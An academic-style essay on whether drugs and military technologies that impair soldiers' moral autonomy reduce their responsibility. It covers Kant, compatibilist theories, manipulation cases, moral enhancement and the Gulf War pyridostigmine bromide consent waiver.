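Kant places the freedom that makes people responsible for their acts outside the natural order. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he discusses a man who tells a malicious lie. We can explain the lie by the man's temperament, circumstances and earlier life, but we still blame him as if none of these had made him do it. Kant says that when the man lies, "it is entirely his fault" (A555/B583).

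A drug or a screen cannot affect Kantian freedom, so it is unclear why either should reduce anyone's blame. In *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, Saunders (2019) imagines two people who each steal a chicken, one of them after somebody has drugged him. The drugged thief is less responsible, and how much less depends on whether he lost control totally, mostly or partly. Saunders also considers a person who needs medication to remain an agent at all. Her freedom seems to come and go as she takes or misses doses, but Kant says that freedom is not in time. On Kant's view, we could not tell from any observation how free she was.

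Kant's example of a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence supports the same conclusion (5:30). If the man keeps his capacity to refuse under that threat, then a soldier surely keeps his when a sergeant shouts at him. A court might still excuse someone who gave in to a threat of hanging.

The prince's threat gives the man a powerful reason to lie, but he is still aware that he ought to refuse, and from this he infers that he can. A drug, however, might prevent him from seeing that it was wrong to send an honest man to his death, and then he would have nothing from which to infer that he could refuse. The same would be true of a soldier whose stimulants stopped him from registering the people in the car as people he might wrong.

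Elsewhere, Kant allows natural conditions to affect how much we blame someone. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he says the degree of imputation depends on the obstacles a person had to overcome (6:228). Rescuing a stranger at great personal sacrifice earns more merit because self-interest stood in the way. Breaking a serious duty deserves more blame when little stood in the way of keeping it. Whether someone acted in agitation or with cool deliberation also matters to Kant. By this standard, a frightened soldier who wrongly fires at the checkpoint deserves less blame than a calm drone operator who makes the same choice with time to think. If a commander gives the operator a drug that causes aggression, the drug adds to the obstacles and reduces the operator's share of the blame.

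Scholars disagree about whether Kant is entitled to these judgements. In *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant's Practical Philosophy* (2015), Claudia Blöser argues that he is, because "responsibility" has two senses: being an accountable person, which is all or nothing, and praise or blame for a particular action, which comes in degrees. Saunders doubts that this or any other solution works as long as Kant keeps freedom outside experience. Patrick Frierson, for example, suggests that common sense can pick out observable markers of responsibility, but Saunders replies that Kant says we cannot experience this freedom.

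Blöser's distinction works well for the frightened soldier, who remains an accountable person but deserves less blame for one act. It works less well for Saunders's patient, who stops being an accountable person when she misses her medicine and becomes one again when she takes it. Even if accountability is all or nothing, whether a person has it at a given time seems to depend on something in the natural world.

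A Kantian can therefore talk of eroding moral autonomy if she means its empirical conditions. To make a moral choice, a soldier has to notice who is in front of him, recognise a reason not to shoot, keep it in mind and hold back an impulse. Sleeplessness, drugs and a blurred screen can all interfere with this to varying degrees.

But she must then give up Kant's claim that the liar is entirely at fault whatever his empirical condition. She also loses the protection Kant gained by putting freedom beyond the reach of science, where, as Saunders points out, no discovery about the natural world could show that we are not free. Once blame depends on the state of a soldier's brain, research could show that he was not responsible, and it might show the same about many people who have never taken a drug. She can still believe in a freedom outside nature, but it will not help her decide which soldiers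 to blame.

She can hold, with Blöser, that a person's standing does not come in degrees even though blame does. A drugged soldier may deserve less blame for what he does than a sober one, but he has the same dignity, and his commanders owe him the same respect.

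## Do other theories of responsibility require autonomy?

Many modern theories of responsibility rely on neither Kant's moral law nor a freedom outside nature. Most are compatibilist, so they place the difference between responsible and excused people in ordinary psychology, which a drug can affect. We can compare them by applying each to the same case.

An army medic secretly stirs a drug into a soldier's coffee. The drug removes fear and raises aggression. An hour later, the soldier's patrol meets a crowd of unarmed villagers shouting and blocking the road. The soldier feels a rage he has never felt before, opens fire and kills three of them. Without the drug, he would have waited for the crowd to go home.

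The drug is imaginary, so we can decide how strong it is. A low dose makes him want to shoot, but he can still see why he shouldn't and hold back. A high dose takes away at least one of these abilities.

### Alternatives and desires

The soldier might say that he could not have done otherwise. This defence assumes that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked in 1969. In a version of his example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is about to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and can make Jones shoot if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not existed.

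Carl Ginet and David Widerker object that Black needs some way to tell what Jones will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If Black sees signs of a cause that guarantees the shooting, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may still be able to back out. Frankfurt later replied that making an action unavoidable, as Black does, is different from bringing it about, as Jones does.

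The medic did more than Black, since his drug helped cause the shooting. This gives the soldier a better excuse than Jones has, but the excuse depends on what the drug did to him, because the lack of an alternative would not be enough to excuse him.

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he does not do so of his own free will. A willing addict wants the craving to move him, so he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have resisted it.

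The soldier resembles the unwilling addict if his rage horrifies him even as he fires. Frankfurt would hold him responsible if he welcomes the rage, as the willing addict welcomes his addiction. But a drug that raises aggression might also make him glad to be aggressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about an addict whose willingness is an effect of the drug, and Frankfurt seems committed to saying that this addict is responsible too.

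On Frankfurt's theory, responsibility does not require moral autonomy. Frankfurt does not require people to have moral or even rational grounds for endorsing a desire, as John Martin Fischer stresses in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010). So a killer who has never been able to understand why killing is wrong can be responsible if he endorses the desire to kill.

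### Control and reasons

Fischer agrees with Frankfurt that Jones can be responsible even though he had no alternative. He and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to act differently, from guidance control, which depends only on how the act actually came about. A person has guidance control when the mechanism that produced his act is his own and is moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean whatever process in him led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation.

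To test whether Jones's mechanism responds to reasons, we leave Black out of the story, keep Jones's way of deciding the same and give him different reasons. Perhaps he would have lowered the gun if he had learned that Smith's daughter was watching. If he would respond to enough reasons like this, he had guidance control when he shot Smith, even though Black made the shooting unavoidable.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza start by requiring only a weakly responsive mechanism, one that would respond to at least some reason to do otherwise. This is too lenient, because a gunman who would spare people in green hats but not children would meet it. Their moderate standard requires a person to recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral reasons. The standard for acting on reasons is lower.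 It requires only that, in some possible situation, the same mechanism would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

The mechanism must also be the soldier's own. Ovenden, in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, explains that people take responsibility for a kind of mechanism by seeing themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces. The soldier has never taken this attitude towards drug-induced rage. If the rage is a separate mechanism, he lacks guidance control and is not responsible. If the drug only slightly influenced his ordinary deliberation, he may have acted from a mechanism he owns. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for telling one mechanism from another, so their theory is hard to apply to low doses.

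Another weakness of the responsiveness test is that a mechanism can respond to many reasons but not to the one that matters. Suppose the drug prevents the soldier from seeing the villagers' fear as a reason to spare them, though he would still stop for an ambulance or a child. His mechanism may pass the test, but it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

### Moral competence and fair blame

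Susan Wolf, who invented the tyrant JoJo, ties responsibility to the ability to act on moral reasons, so she thinks blame requires that a person could have acted differently but praise does not. If another member of the patrol were so decent that he could not have brought himself to fire on the villagers, he would still deserve praise on Wolf's view, because being able to do something terrible would not make him any freer. But she thinks it is unreasonable to blame someone who could not have acted as reason required. The soldier on a high dose could not have done so, so on her view he is not to blame.

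Wolf holds that people can be blamed only if they had an alternative, so she has to answer the argument that determinism leaves nobody with alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that physical laws could determine everything our bodies do without our psychology determining what we choose. She sees no support for the idea that our psychology determines our choices.

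R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar requirement in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by asking when it is fair to hold people responsible. He thinks it is fair to hold people to a moral demand only if they have the power to grasp moral reasons and govern their conduct by them. Fischer objects that a person can be responsible even when it would be unfair to hold him responsible. In O'Connor and Sandis, he points out that resenting a goldfish is a category mistake. Resenting a person may be unfair without being a category mistake.

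Wolf and Wallace come closest to saying that responsibility requires moral autonomy. The abilities they require, like Brink and Nelkin's normative competence, are almost the same as those in our definition of moral autonomy, and neither philosopher excuses people who have these abilities and fail to use them. On a low dose, the soldier could see that the villagers were unarmed and could have held his fire. He is therefore to blame, though perhaps less than a sober man, because the drug made it harder to use these abilities.

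The philosopher P. F. Strawson started from the emotions involved in blame. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he observed that we resent people who hurt us out of malice or contempt much more than people who hurt us by accident, because we care about their attitudes towards us. A man who shows that he did not know the gun was loaded has an excuse, so we stop resenting him for the shot but still treat him as a normal member of the moral community.

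Strawson thought that some people, such as small children and people with severe psychosis, are exempt from resentment because they cannot take part in ordinary moral relations. We may try to manage, train or treat them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thought that regarding someone as an object of treatment rules out attitudes such as resentment.

Some exemptions are temporary. Strawson included people who were "not themselves" or were acting under hypnotic suggestion, and the soldier on a high dose belongs with them. If his comrades knew about the coffee, they would take away his rifle and wait for the drug to wear off. Strawson did not specify which ability an exempt person lacks, but Gary Watson has suggested that it is the ability to take part in a moral conversation. On this view, the soldier is not exempt if he could have understood a comrade who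 shouted that the villagers had done nothing wrong.

### Blame without personal autonomy

These conditions are modest, but many philosophers set a much higher standard for autonomy. Arpaly's *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories* discusses Laura Ekstrom's proposal that people act autonomously only on motives that they have evaluated by their own idea of the good, formed without coercion, and made consistent with their other attitudes. The murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, who is deeply divided about what he does, would probably not meet this standard. He is still responsible for the murder, and Ekstrom does not claim otherwise.

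Weak-willed people raise the same problem. A sentry might think he ought to stay at his post but slip away for a cigarette. Fischer argues that such people act freely enough to deserve blame, but he doubts that they act autonomously, since they go against their own judgement. He concludes in O'Connor and Sandis that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, because autonomy also requires "listening to one's own voice".

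Marina Oshana separates responsibility and autonomy more sharply. As Radoilska (2022) explains in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, Oshana takes autonomy to mean directing one's own life over time, which requires only the ability to make consistent plans and find ways to carry them out. To be responsible, a person must be able to understand moral considerations as reasons. A man who lets others run his life lacks autonomy, but we can still blame him for what he does if he can understand moral criticism.

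Some people may also be autonomous without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Alfred Mele with philosophers who define autonomy as the ability to assess one's motives against one's other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. A person can do this even if all his beliefs about what he has reason to do are false. Michael McKenna argues in *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency* that, on one reasonable account of autonomy, neither autonomy nor responsibility is necessary for the other. One of his reasons is that an autonomous agent needs to know less than a responsible one. If he is right, Fischer cannot treat responsibility as a condition of autonomy in general.

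Those who think responsibility requires autonomy can say that we blame weak-willed people indirectly, for some earlier autonomous failure. Arpaly considers an example from David Velleman, who imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. In the weeks before the meeting, his accumulated grievances have hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and his replies grow sharper until they part in anger. Afterwards he feels that it was his resentment speaking, not him. Velleman denies that he acted fully autonomously, but suggests he may be to blame for failing to keep watch on his resentment.

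Arpaly replies that we often blame people for outbursts they had no warning of, or did everything they could to prevent. Velleman's suggestion also cannot explain praise. Ending the friendship, even in a burst of anger, might deserve praise if the friend had been behaving more and more immorally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that weak-willed people are accountable because of how they relate to what they are doing now, not simply because of some earlier autonomous act.

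Arpaly also offers a simpler explanation of why we exempt animals. When a dog destroys a girl's favourite toy dinosaur, we do not blame the dog, because it cannot understand that the toy is hers or that she loves it. We do not need to ask whether the dog endorses its desires.

The second step of Pfaff's argument, that responsibility requires moral autonomy, is therefore plausible only if moral autonomy means control over one's actions and a modest moral competence. The sentry has both. Responsibility does not require personal autonomy, and people can be responsible even when they don't follow their own best judgement. To show that an army makes its recruits less to blame for what they do, we would need evidence that they had become less able to recognise moral reasons or act on them, not just that they had become more submissive.

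Frankfurt would reject even this modest version of the step. But his theory is least convincing when a drug has produced both a soldier's desire and the soldier's approval of it.

### When someone else supplies the motive

Philosophers use stories about manipulation to test whether responsibility depends on where our motives come from. In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele describes Sally, one of the kindest people in the world. Overnight, brainwashers give her the values of Chuck, who enjoys killing, and the next day she kills someone. Her desires fit together as well as Chuck's do, but Mele thinks she is not responsible, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control what she values.

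Derk Pereboom uses four such cases against compatibilism in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In all of them, a man called Plum reasons selfishly and commits a murder, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists propose. Only the cause of his selfish reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
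3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a world where physical causes determine everything.

Most people would not blame Plum while neuroscientists are controlling his mind. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the last case either, and that nobody else is if determinism is true.

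Pfaff says that people cannot be fully responsible if factors independent of their will determine their choices. But a soldier's genes and childhood are also independent of his will. To excuse the soldier because of the drug without excusing everyone else, Pfaff has to explain how the drug differs from genes and childhood.

Historicists answer that it matters how a person acquired his motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* calls their theories externalist, because they make responsibility depend on more than a person's present psychology. Fischer and Ravizza are historicists, since they require people to have taken responsibility for the mechanisms they act on. The soldier has not done so, because he doesn't know about the drug. A man who had taken it on twenty patrols and knew what it did to him might have taken responsibility for its effects. But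 historicists also have to say which histories excuse people. The encyclopedia warns that this is very hard to do without relying on the distinction they are trying to explain.

Structuralists say that only a person's present psychology matters. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what he then does. Nobody chooses the character he starts life with, so having motives that come from outside is not by itself an excuse. McKenna recommends taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. If we start by thinking that a normal Plum may well be responsible, and the cases do not differ in any relevant way, we should be less sure that the Plum manipulated by neuroscientists is not responsible.

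The two sides will often agree about the soldier. Sally lost all her old values, but a drug that lasts a few hours may leave the soldier's values as they were, in conflict with his rage. A structuralist can excuse him because of this conflict, or because a high dose took away his moral competence. The two sides disagree when the drug makes him wholeheartedly glad to kill but leaves him able to see why he shouldn't. Here the historicists have the better answer, because on the structuralist view the medic could make an innocent man guilty of murder just by secretly changing what he wants.

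### Taking the drug knowingly

Now suppose the soldier took a high dose himself, knowing it might make him attack people. He would have had no more control when he fired than if the medic had drugged him, but we would still blame him. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be to blame for something he did without control if he was to blame for giving up control earlier. We reason the same way about a driver who was too drunk to brake in time.

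Tracing works only if the soldier was able to refuse the drug and knew, or should have known, roughly what might happen. Arpaly describes a woman who knows that a large espresso, or a missed dose of lithium, tends to make her irritable. If she ignores this and then yells at a friend, she is guilty of negligence.

Any of the theories can use tracing. The last column of the table assumes that the soldier took the drug freely and understood the risk.

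| Theory | Secret low dose | Secret high dose | High dose taken knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible if he endorsed his rage | Responsible if he endorsed his rage | Responsible if he endorsed his rage, otherwise by tracing |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible if he acted from his ordinary deliberation | Not responsible, because the mechanism was not his own | Responsible by tracing |
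| Wolf | To blame, because he could have held his fire | Not to blame | To blame by tracing |
| Wallace | To blame, perhaps less than a sober man | Unfair to blame him | Fair to blame him by tracing |
| Strawson | Open to resentment | Exempt until the drug wears off | Open to resentment for taking the drug |

Tracing does not settle how much he is to blame. Suppose two soldiers knowingly take the same pill. One meets the villagers and kills three of them, while the other meets nobody. If we blame them only for taking the pill, they are equally to blame. But if we blame the first soldier for the deaths as well, he is more to blame than the second, partly because villagers happened to be on the road.

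Tracing may also not account for all of his blame. Arpaly argues that people who act from sadism or racial hatred are to blame for acting on that motive, even if they have done everything they can to control it. Someone who takes your chocolate can offer the excuse that he has not eaten for 24 hours, but nobody can excuse cruelty by saying that he has gone 24 hours without seeing a person in pain. So if the drug released a hatred of the villagers that the soldier already had, he may deserve some blame even when he knew nothing about the drug. This argument does not apply if the drug created a rage that had nothing to do with him.

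In practice, a soldier who takes a pill may know very little about it. His commander might order him to take it and tell him only that it will keep him awake. The soldier could be punished for disobeying, and he would have no reason to think the pill might make him attack anyone. We could not trace the killings to a culpable choice of his, but we might trace them to one made by his commander, if the commander knew what the pill could do.

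## Must whatever undermines moral autonomy be prohibited or justified?

In the third step of his argument, Pfaff infers that because morality depends on moral autonomy, whatever undermines that autonomy must be prohibited or justified. As it stands, this doesn't follow. The duty to repay money depends on someone having borrowed it, but we have no duty to keep people in debt. Nor do people have to justify going to sleep, even though they must be awake to make moral choices.

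Pfaff therefore needs another premise, for example that we owe it to people not to damage their moral autonomy. In *Moral Autonomy and the Ethics of Soldier Enhancement* (2018), he starts from Kant's claim that only a good will is good without qualification, and infers that it is wrong to interfere with its proper exercise. But someone who thinks that nothing is better than a good will might still damage one good will to save ten others. Schaab would add that Kant does not derive duties from the value of things. The duties Kant lists are a better place to look for the premise.

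### Using people and stupefying oneself

Kant's Humanity Formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). People use each other as means all the time, as a lieutenant uses a cook to get breakfast. Kant objects only to using someone *merely* as a means, as a man does when he borrows money on a false promise. The lender cannot possibly agree to this, because the deception works only if he doesn't know about it (4:429–430). Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill have developed this remark into a test of possible consent, under which the other person must have a real chance to agree or refuse. Deception and coercion take that chance away, even from a victim who would have agreed.

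Pfaff also reads the formula as a rule about consent, but he uses "consent" in three senses. He begins with actual consent, saying that we must at least treat people in ways to which they have consented. Since few thieves agree to go to prison, he adds that people consent through their actions and not their desires. Kant denied this about punishment, writing that a person suffers it because he willed a punishable action, not because he willed the punishment (6:335). Later, Pfaff relies on what a rational soldier would have chosen. These senses put soldiers in very different positions. One soldier said yes, another enlisted and so perhaps agreed to whatever followed, and a third would have said yes if asked.

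None of these versions singles out moral autonomy for protection. An anaesthetist leaves a patient unable to make moral choices for several hours, but does not wrong her if she agreed to the operation. An officer who makes his men work on his private farm uses them merely as means without impairing their moral judgement.

Kant comes closer to the missing premise when he discusses duties to oneself. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that a person who kills himself destroys the subject of morality in his own person, and so does what he can to root morality out of the world (6:423). Kant can move here from "morality depends on this" to "do not destroy it" because he thinks morality is an end in itself, which a person may not sacrifice for some purpose he happens to have.

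He then condemns drunkenness and gluttony because they stupefy a person (6:427). A drunk man, he says, is like a mere animal and for a time cannot do anything that takes skill and deliberation. Kant insists that damage to health does not make drunkenness a vice, since it would give us only a rule of prudence. He considers opium seductive because it brings dreamy euphoria, freedom from care and even imagined strength, followed by dejection and a need for more. But he permits opium and spirits as medicines, and he wonders whether a host may serve wine almost to the point of intoxication because it gets people talking (6:428). So even Kant does not forbid every temporary loss of judgement.

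These are duties that the soldier owes to himself. To show that an army must not stupefy him, we need a duty that others owe him. One such duty, according to Kant, is not to tempt people into acts for which their conscience could later torment them (6:394). An army that hands out a drug likely to make men shoot villagers seems to violate this duty. The duty applies less clearly to a weapon that makes the choice itself, because nobody tempts the sleeping soldier into such an act.

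### A ban, a presumption or a value?

Even if we accept this premise, we need to know how strong the protection is. Suppose the enemy has a gas that permanently destroys people's ability to tell right from wrong. A sentry with a special headset can detect the gas in time to warn the 40 people in her camp. While she wears it, and for the rest of that day, she can attend only to the signal, so she cannot weigh a moral choice. She is unarmed, and somebody else looks after her.

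An absolute ban on undermining moral autonomy would forbid the headset even if she volunteered. Forty people would then permanently lose the autonomy that she would have lost for a day. A defender of the ban can reply that a duty not to damage autonomy ourselves is different from a duty to prevent the enemy from damaging it. This distinction makes the ban consistent, but the ban would still forbid an anaesthetist to put a willing patient to sleep. Pfaff cannot want an absolute ban, since he allows justified exceptions.

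On a second reading, there is a presumption against undermining moral autonomy, but strong reasons can override it. The sentry may wear the headset if she agrees, the effect wears off, and no alarm would do the job as well. If her commander forces her to wear it, a good result is no longer enough to justify it, because he is using her in a way she has refused. People who hold this view disagree about whether he may still force her in order to save 40 others, since the presumption requires a weighty reason but doesn't specify how weighty.

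If moral autonomy is a value to be maximised, the commander should force the headset on her, even if it destroyed her judgement permanently, because forty people's autonomy counts for more than one person's. By the same reasoning, he should sacrifice 39 people to save 40. The Humanity Formula forbids treating people this way. Someone who weighs moral autonomy against other goods, such as lives or speed, can avoid some of these results, but must also allow an army to give up a good deal of autonomy if it gains enough speed.

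All three readings are compatible with the words "prohibited or justified". A commander who says that the headset saves money has given a reason to permit it, though a bad one. Until we know which reasons count and how strong they must be, Pfaff's third step mainly assigns the burden of proof. That is still useful, because an army then has to explain itself before it issues the headset. But most things that might hurt people, such as lorries, call for the same explanation.

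### The freedom to do wrong

A technology can also take away a choice by making a wrong act impossible. The British philosopher John Harris objects to some ways of doing this in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He was replying to Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who had argued that modern weapons let a few people kill so many others that we should look for biomedical ways of making people more moral. Harris quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that if a treatment made it impossible for people to do wrong, they would no longer be choosing the good, so there would be no virtue in their doing it.

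Savulescu and Persson reply in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012) that a treatment need not work like this. It might instead strengthen people's sympathy or sense of justice, and a kind man who could never bring himself to torture anyone is no less free than a cruel one. Wolf says much the same about the decent soldier who cannot fire on the villagers.

Savulescu and Persson then imagine a treatment that does take away the freedom to fall: the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores lies and petty cheating, but when someone intends to commit murder or another grave wrong, it changes the intention, and the person believes he changed his own mind. People who never form such intentions are unaffected and act well for their own reasons, just as Frankfurt's Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons while Black stands by. Savulescu and Persson accept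 that the machine reduces the freedom of would-be murderers, but they think preventing murder is worth the loss. They also compare someone who agrees to be connected to the machine with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast.

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2014), replies that the machine would make everyone less free, including people whose intentions it never changes. Somebody has to decide which intentions it will change, and everyone else lives at that person's mercy. This objection would be very strong in an army, because the people who set the machine might also want it to remove their soldiers' intention to disobey.

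Harris's argument is persuasive about the God Machine but not about every device that prevents a wrong. Suppose a rifle locks when its sensor detects a small child in front of it. A soldier who wants to shoot the child can still form the intention and pull the trigger, and we can blame him for trying. The rifle takes away his opportunity to kill but not his capacity for moral choice. If this counts as undermining his moral autonomy, it is about as easy to justify as a lock on a door. The God Machine interferes with the deliberation itself, which is a greater loss. It might still be right to use it against a man about to kill hundreds, because his victims would lose their lives and every choice they might have made.

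Fabiano (2023) argues in *Should Weaponised Moral Enhancement Replace Lethal Aggression in War?* that armies could use moral enhancement to manipulate the dispositions of enemy combatants, and that current international law does not clearly prohibit it. A spray that made the men in a trench unwilling to kill, for example, would interfere with their moral autonomy, but a shell would end it by killing them. If the aim is to maximise autonomy, the spray is clearly better. Someone who objects to the spray but not to the shell has to explain why it is worse to change a man's mind by force than to kill him. She might say that the shell at least treats him as an opponent with a mind of his own, but most of the men would probably still prefer the spray.

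### Pfaff's tests for acquiring a technology

To decide whether a new technology is justified, Pfaff asks what moral effect it has, whether it is necessary, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the good.

A technology with an acceptable moral effect must also comply with the laws of war, which rule out weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Pfaff adds that leaders should avoid deceiving or coercing their own soldiers and should obtain their consent where possible. Soldiers accept the risk that the enemy will kill them but do not expect their own leaders to, so the army has less freedom to expose them to a poorly tested drug than to send them into battle.

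Pfaff also thinks that a mere offer can be coercive. A soldier who must choose between a pill that may make him ill in ten years and a much greater chance of dying next week will take the pill, and Pfaff concludes that his consent counts for little. But such a choice does not seem enough to show coercion, because a cancer patient who chooses chemotherapy faces a similar one, and we do not say that her doctor coerced her. The doctor did not give her cancer, though, while the army that offers the pill also decides who goes into battle. Pfaff's remedy addresses this difference. For enhancements that make soldiers more lethal, he requires informed volunteers and says that those who refuse must not have to face as much risk as those who accept (*Moral Autonomy and the Ethics of Soldier Enhancement*). He is more willing to override consent for defensive measures, which protect soldiers without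 making commanders more likely to send them forward.

The test of necessity is stricter than ordinary military necessity, which permits whatever achieves a legitimate aim most efficiently. Pfaff objects that this ignores the harm of breaking a norm. Suppose an air force can fly the same number of missions either by giving its pilots amphetamines or by training more crews and moving its bases closer. The drugs are cheaper, but Pfaff says the air force should choose the crews and bases if it can sustain them, even if they are less efficient. The technology must also prevent a disadvantage, not merely confer an advantage. He takes this requirement from Albert Einstein, who regretted urging the United States to build the atomic bomb but thought the danger that Germany would build one gave him some excuse.

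Proportionality then works as a limit. Nobody can say exactly how many lives a hill is worth, so Pfaff asks only that we reject options whose harms are clearly excessive. For every harm they foresee, however unlikely, planners should ask whether the technology would still have been worth it if that harm came about. They should also prepare controls for harms they cannot foresee. Pfaff lists autonomy among the goods planners should weigh, along with justice, well-being and social stability.

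The tests therefore combine two of our readings. Consent and necessity work like a presumption, while proportionality treats autonomy as one value among several. In a hard case, it matters a great deal which reading we apply, and Pfaff gives a real example.

### The pills in the Gulf

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1990 American commanders feared that it would use nerve agents against their troops. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that muscles and nerves need to switch off a signal. Pyridostigmine bromide binds to some of this enzyme for a few hours, shielding it from the nerve agent, and then releases it. The tablets do little on their own but are meant to help the antidotes a soldier injects after an attack. Pfaff sometimes calls the drug a vaccine, but it gives no immunity.

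Doctors had long prescribed the drug for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it for use against nerve agents, so the military would normally have needed each soldier's informed consent. In December 1990 the agency issued a rule that let its commissioner decide whether obtaining consent from troops was "not feasible under combat conditions" (FDA, 1997). The Department of Defense applied for such a decision within days, citing the demands of combat. The commissioner, David Kessler, agreed in January 1991. In his reply (*Letter from David Kessler, M.D., Commissioner, Food and Drug Administration*, 1991), he accepted that there was no satisfactory alternative and that withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' interests. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued on behalf of an anonymous soldier on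 11 January, six days before the air war began. It lost because a federal appeals court held that the rule was within the FDA's discretion, as Public Citizen later acknowledged.

The number of people who took the pills is uncertain. *Moral Autonomy and the Ethics of Soldier Enhancement* puts the number ordered to take them at more than 600,000. Wolfendale and Clarke (2008), in *Paternalism, Consent, and the Use of Experimental Drugs in the Military*, report that the military issued them to 696,562 troops and that two thirds of these, or about 464,000, took them. Government Executive's *Gulf War Drug Experiment* (1996) reports that 250,000 troops received protection against chemical weapons, and that some of them got the experimental drug without their consent. Pfaff's figure of more than 600,000 seems close to the number of troops who were issued the pills, but unit commanders decided whether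 their troops should take them.

The pills' long-term effects are also less certain than Pfaff suggests when he writes that studies found the drug had caused memory problems, pain and rashes. In 2000, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found too little evidence to decide whether the drug had lasting effects. In 2008, the Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses concluded that the pills and pesticides were causes of the chronic illness many veterans had developed. Much of the evidence comes from veterans' memories of what they took, and those who fell ill may remember their pills better than those who stayed well.

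Iraq did not attack with nerve agent, but in March 1991 American troops blew up Iraqi rockets at Khamisiyah without realising that some contained sarin. The Pentagon later estimated that about 100,000 troops might have been exposed to low levels of it, although Pfaff says that no soldiers were exposed to nerve agent. The possible exposure makes it harder to tell which illnesses the pills caused.

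### Would a rational soldier have agreed?

Pfaff defends the waiver, with reservations, using the political philosopher Arthur Isak Applbaum's principle that it is fair to act without people's consent if nobody ends up worse off and at least one person ends up better off. Applbaum illustrates this with a story by Bernard Williams. An army captain who is about to shoot 20 villagers tells a visitor called Jim that he will release 19 of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, all 20 will die. If Jim picks the victim at random, each villager's chance of survival rises from zero to 19 in 20. (Pfaff's 2018 text gives it as one in 20, which is the chance of being shot.) The villagers have not consented, but Jim can tell each of them that he is acting for that person's sake.

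The pills do not fit this principle well. The villager whom Jim shoots would have died anyway, so he is no worse off than if Jim had refused. But a soldier who fell ill because of the pills, in a war without a nerve-gas attack, is worse off than if he had never taken them. Pfaff sees this and replies that we should look at what soldiers would have chosen before they knew who would be attacked. This weakens the principle considerably, because it now requires only that everyone's prospects improve, not that nobody end up worse off.

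Whether they did improve depends on numbers that were largely guesswork in January 1991. Let *p* be the chance that a soldier is exposed to nerve agent, *s* how much the pills would then raise his chance of survival, and *q* the chance that they make him chronically ill. If *D* is how bad death would be for him and *H* how bad the illness would be, he should want the pills when *p* × *s* × *D* is greater than *q* × *H*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pills raise his chance of surviving an attack by 20 percentage points, that they make 5 soldiers in 100 chronically ill, and that he considers this illness a fifth as bad as death. He should take them if the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, because they would then prevent two deaths in every 100 soldiers and do harm equivalent to one, but he should refuse them if it is 2 per cent.

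The pills may also have been of limited use against the weapons Iraq had. The FDA did not approve them until 2003, and then only for soman, on the basis of animal studies. Iraq is known to have produced tabun, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. Public Citizen has claimed that the pills could make the antidotes for sarin and VX less effective. American planners did not know exactly what Iraq had, so it was reasonable to prepare for soman, but some rational soldiers might still have refused the pills.

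If the benefits of the pills so clearly outweighed the risks, most soldiers would have taken them when asked, and the waiver made a difference only to those who would have refused. Some of them might have had good reasons, such as asthma, which the drug can aggravate. The strongest argument for compelling them is that their refusal could affect their comrades. Wolfendale and Clarke imagine a division in which only some soldiers have taken the drug. After an attack, the protected soldiers would have to nurse the unprotected ones, and the whole division might be unable to fight. This may be a good reason to override consent, but it is not Applbaum's, because a commander who compels a soldier for the sake of the division cannot tell him that it is for his own sake.

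### Was it really impossible to ask?

The physician Ross Boyce is one of the waiver's sharpest critics. The Defense Department had been stockpiling the tablets since 1986, but in more than four years it had not gathered the data needed to show whether they were safe for healthy people. According to *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Boyce thinks the claim that consent was "not feasible" was code for "non-consent is not acceptable". The difficulty was that soldiers might refuse the pill, since asking them would not have taken long.

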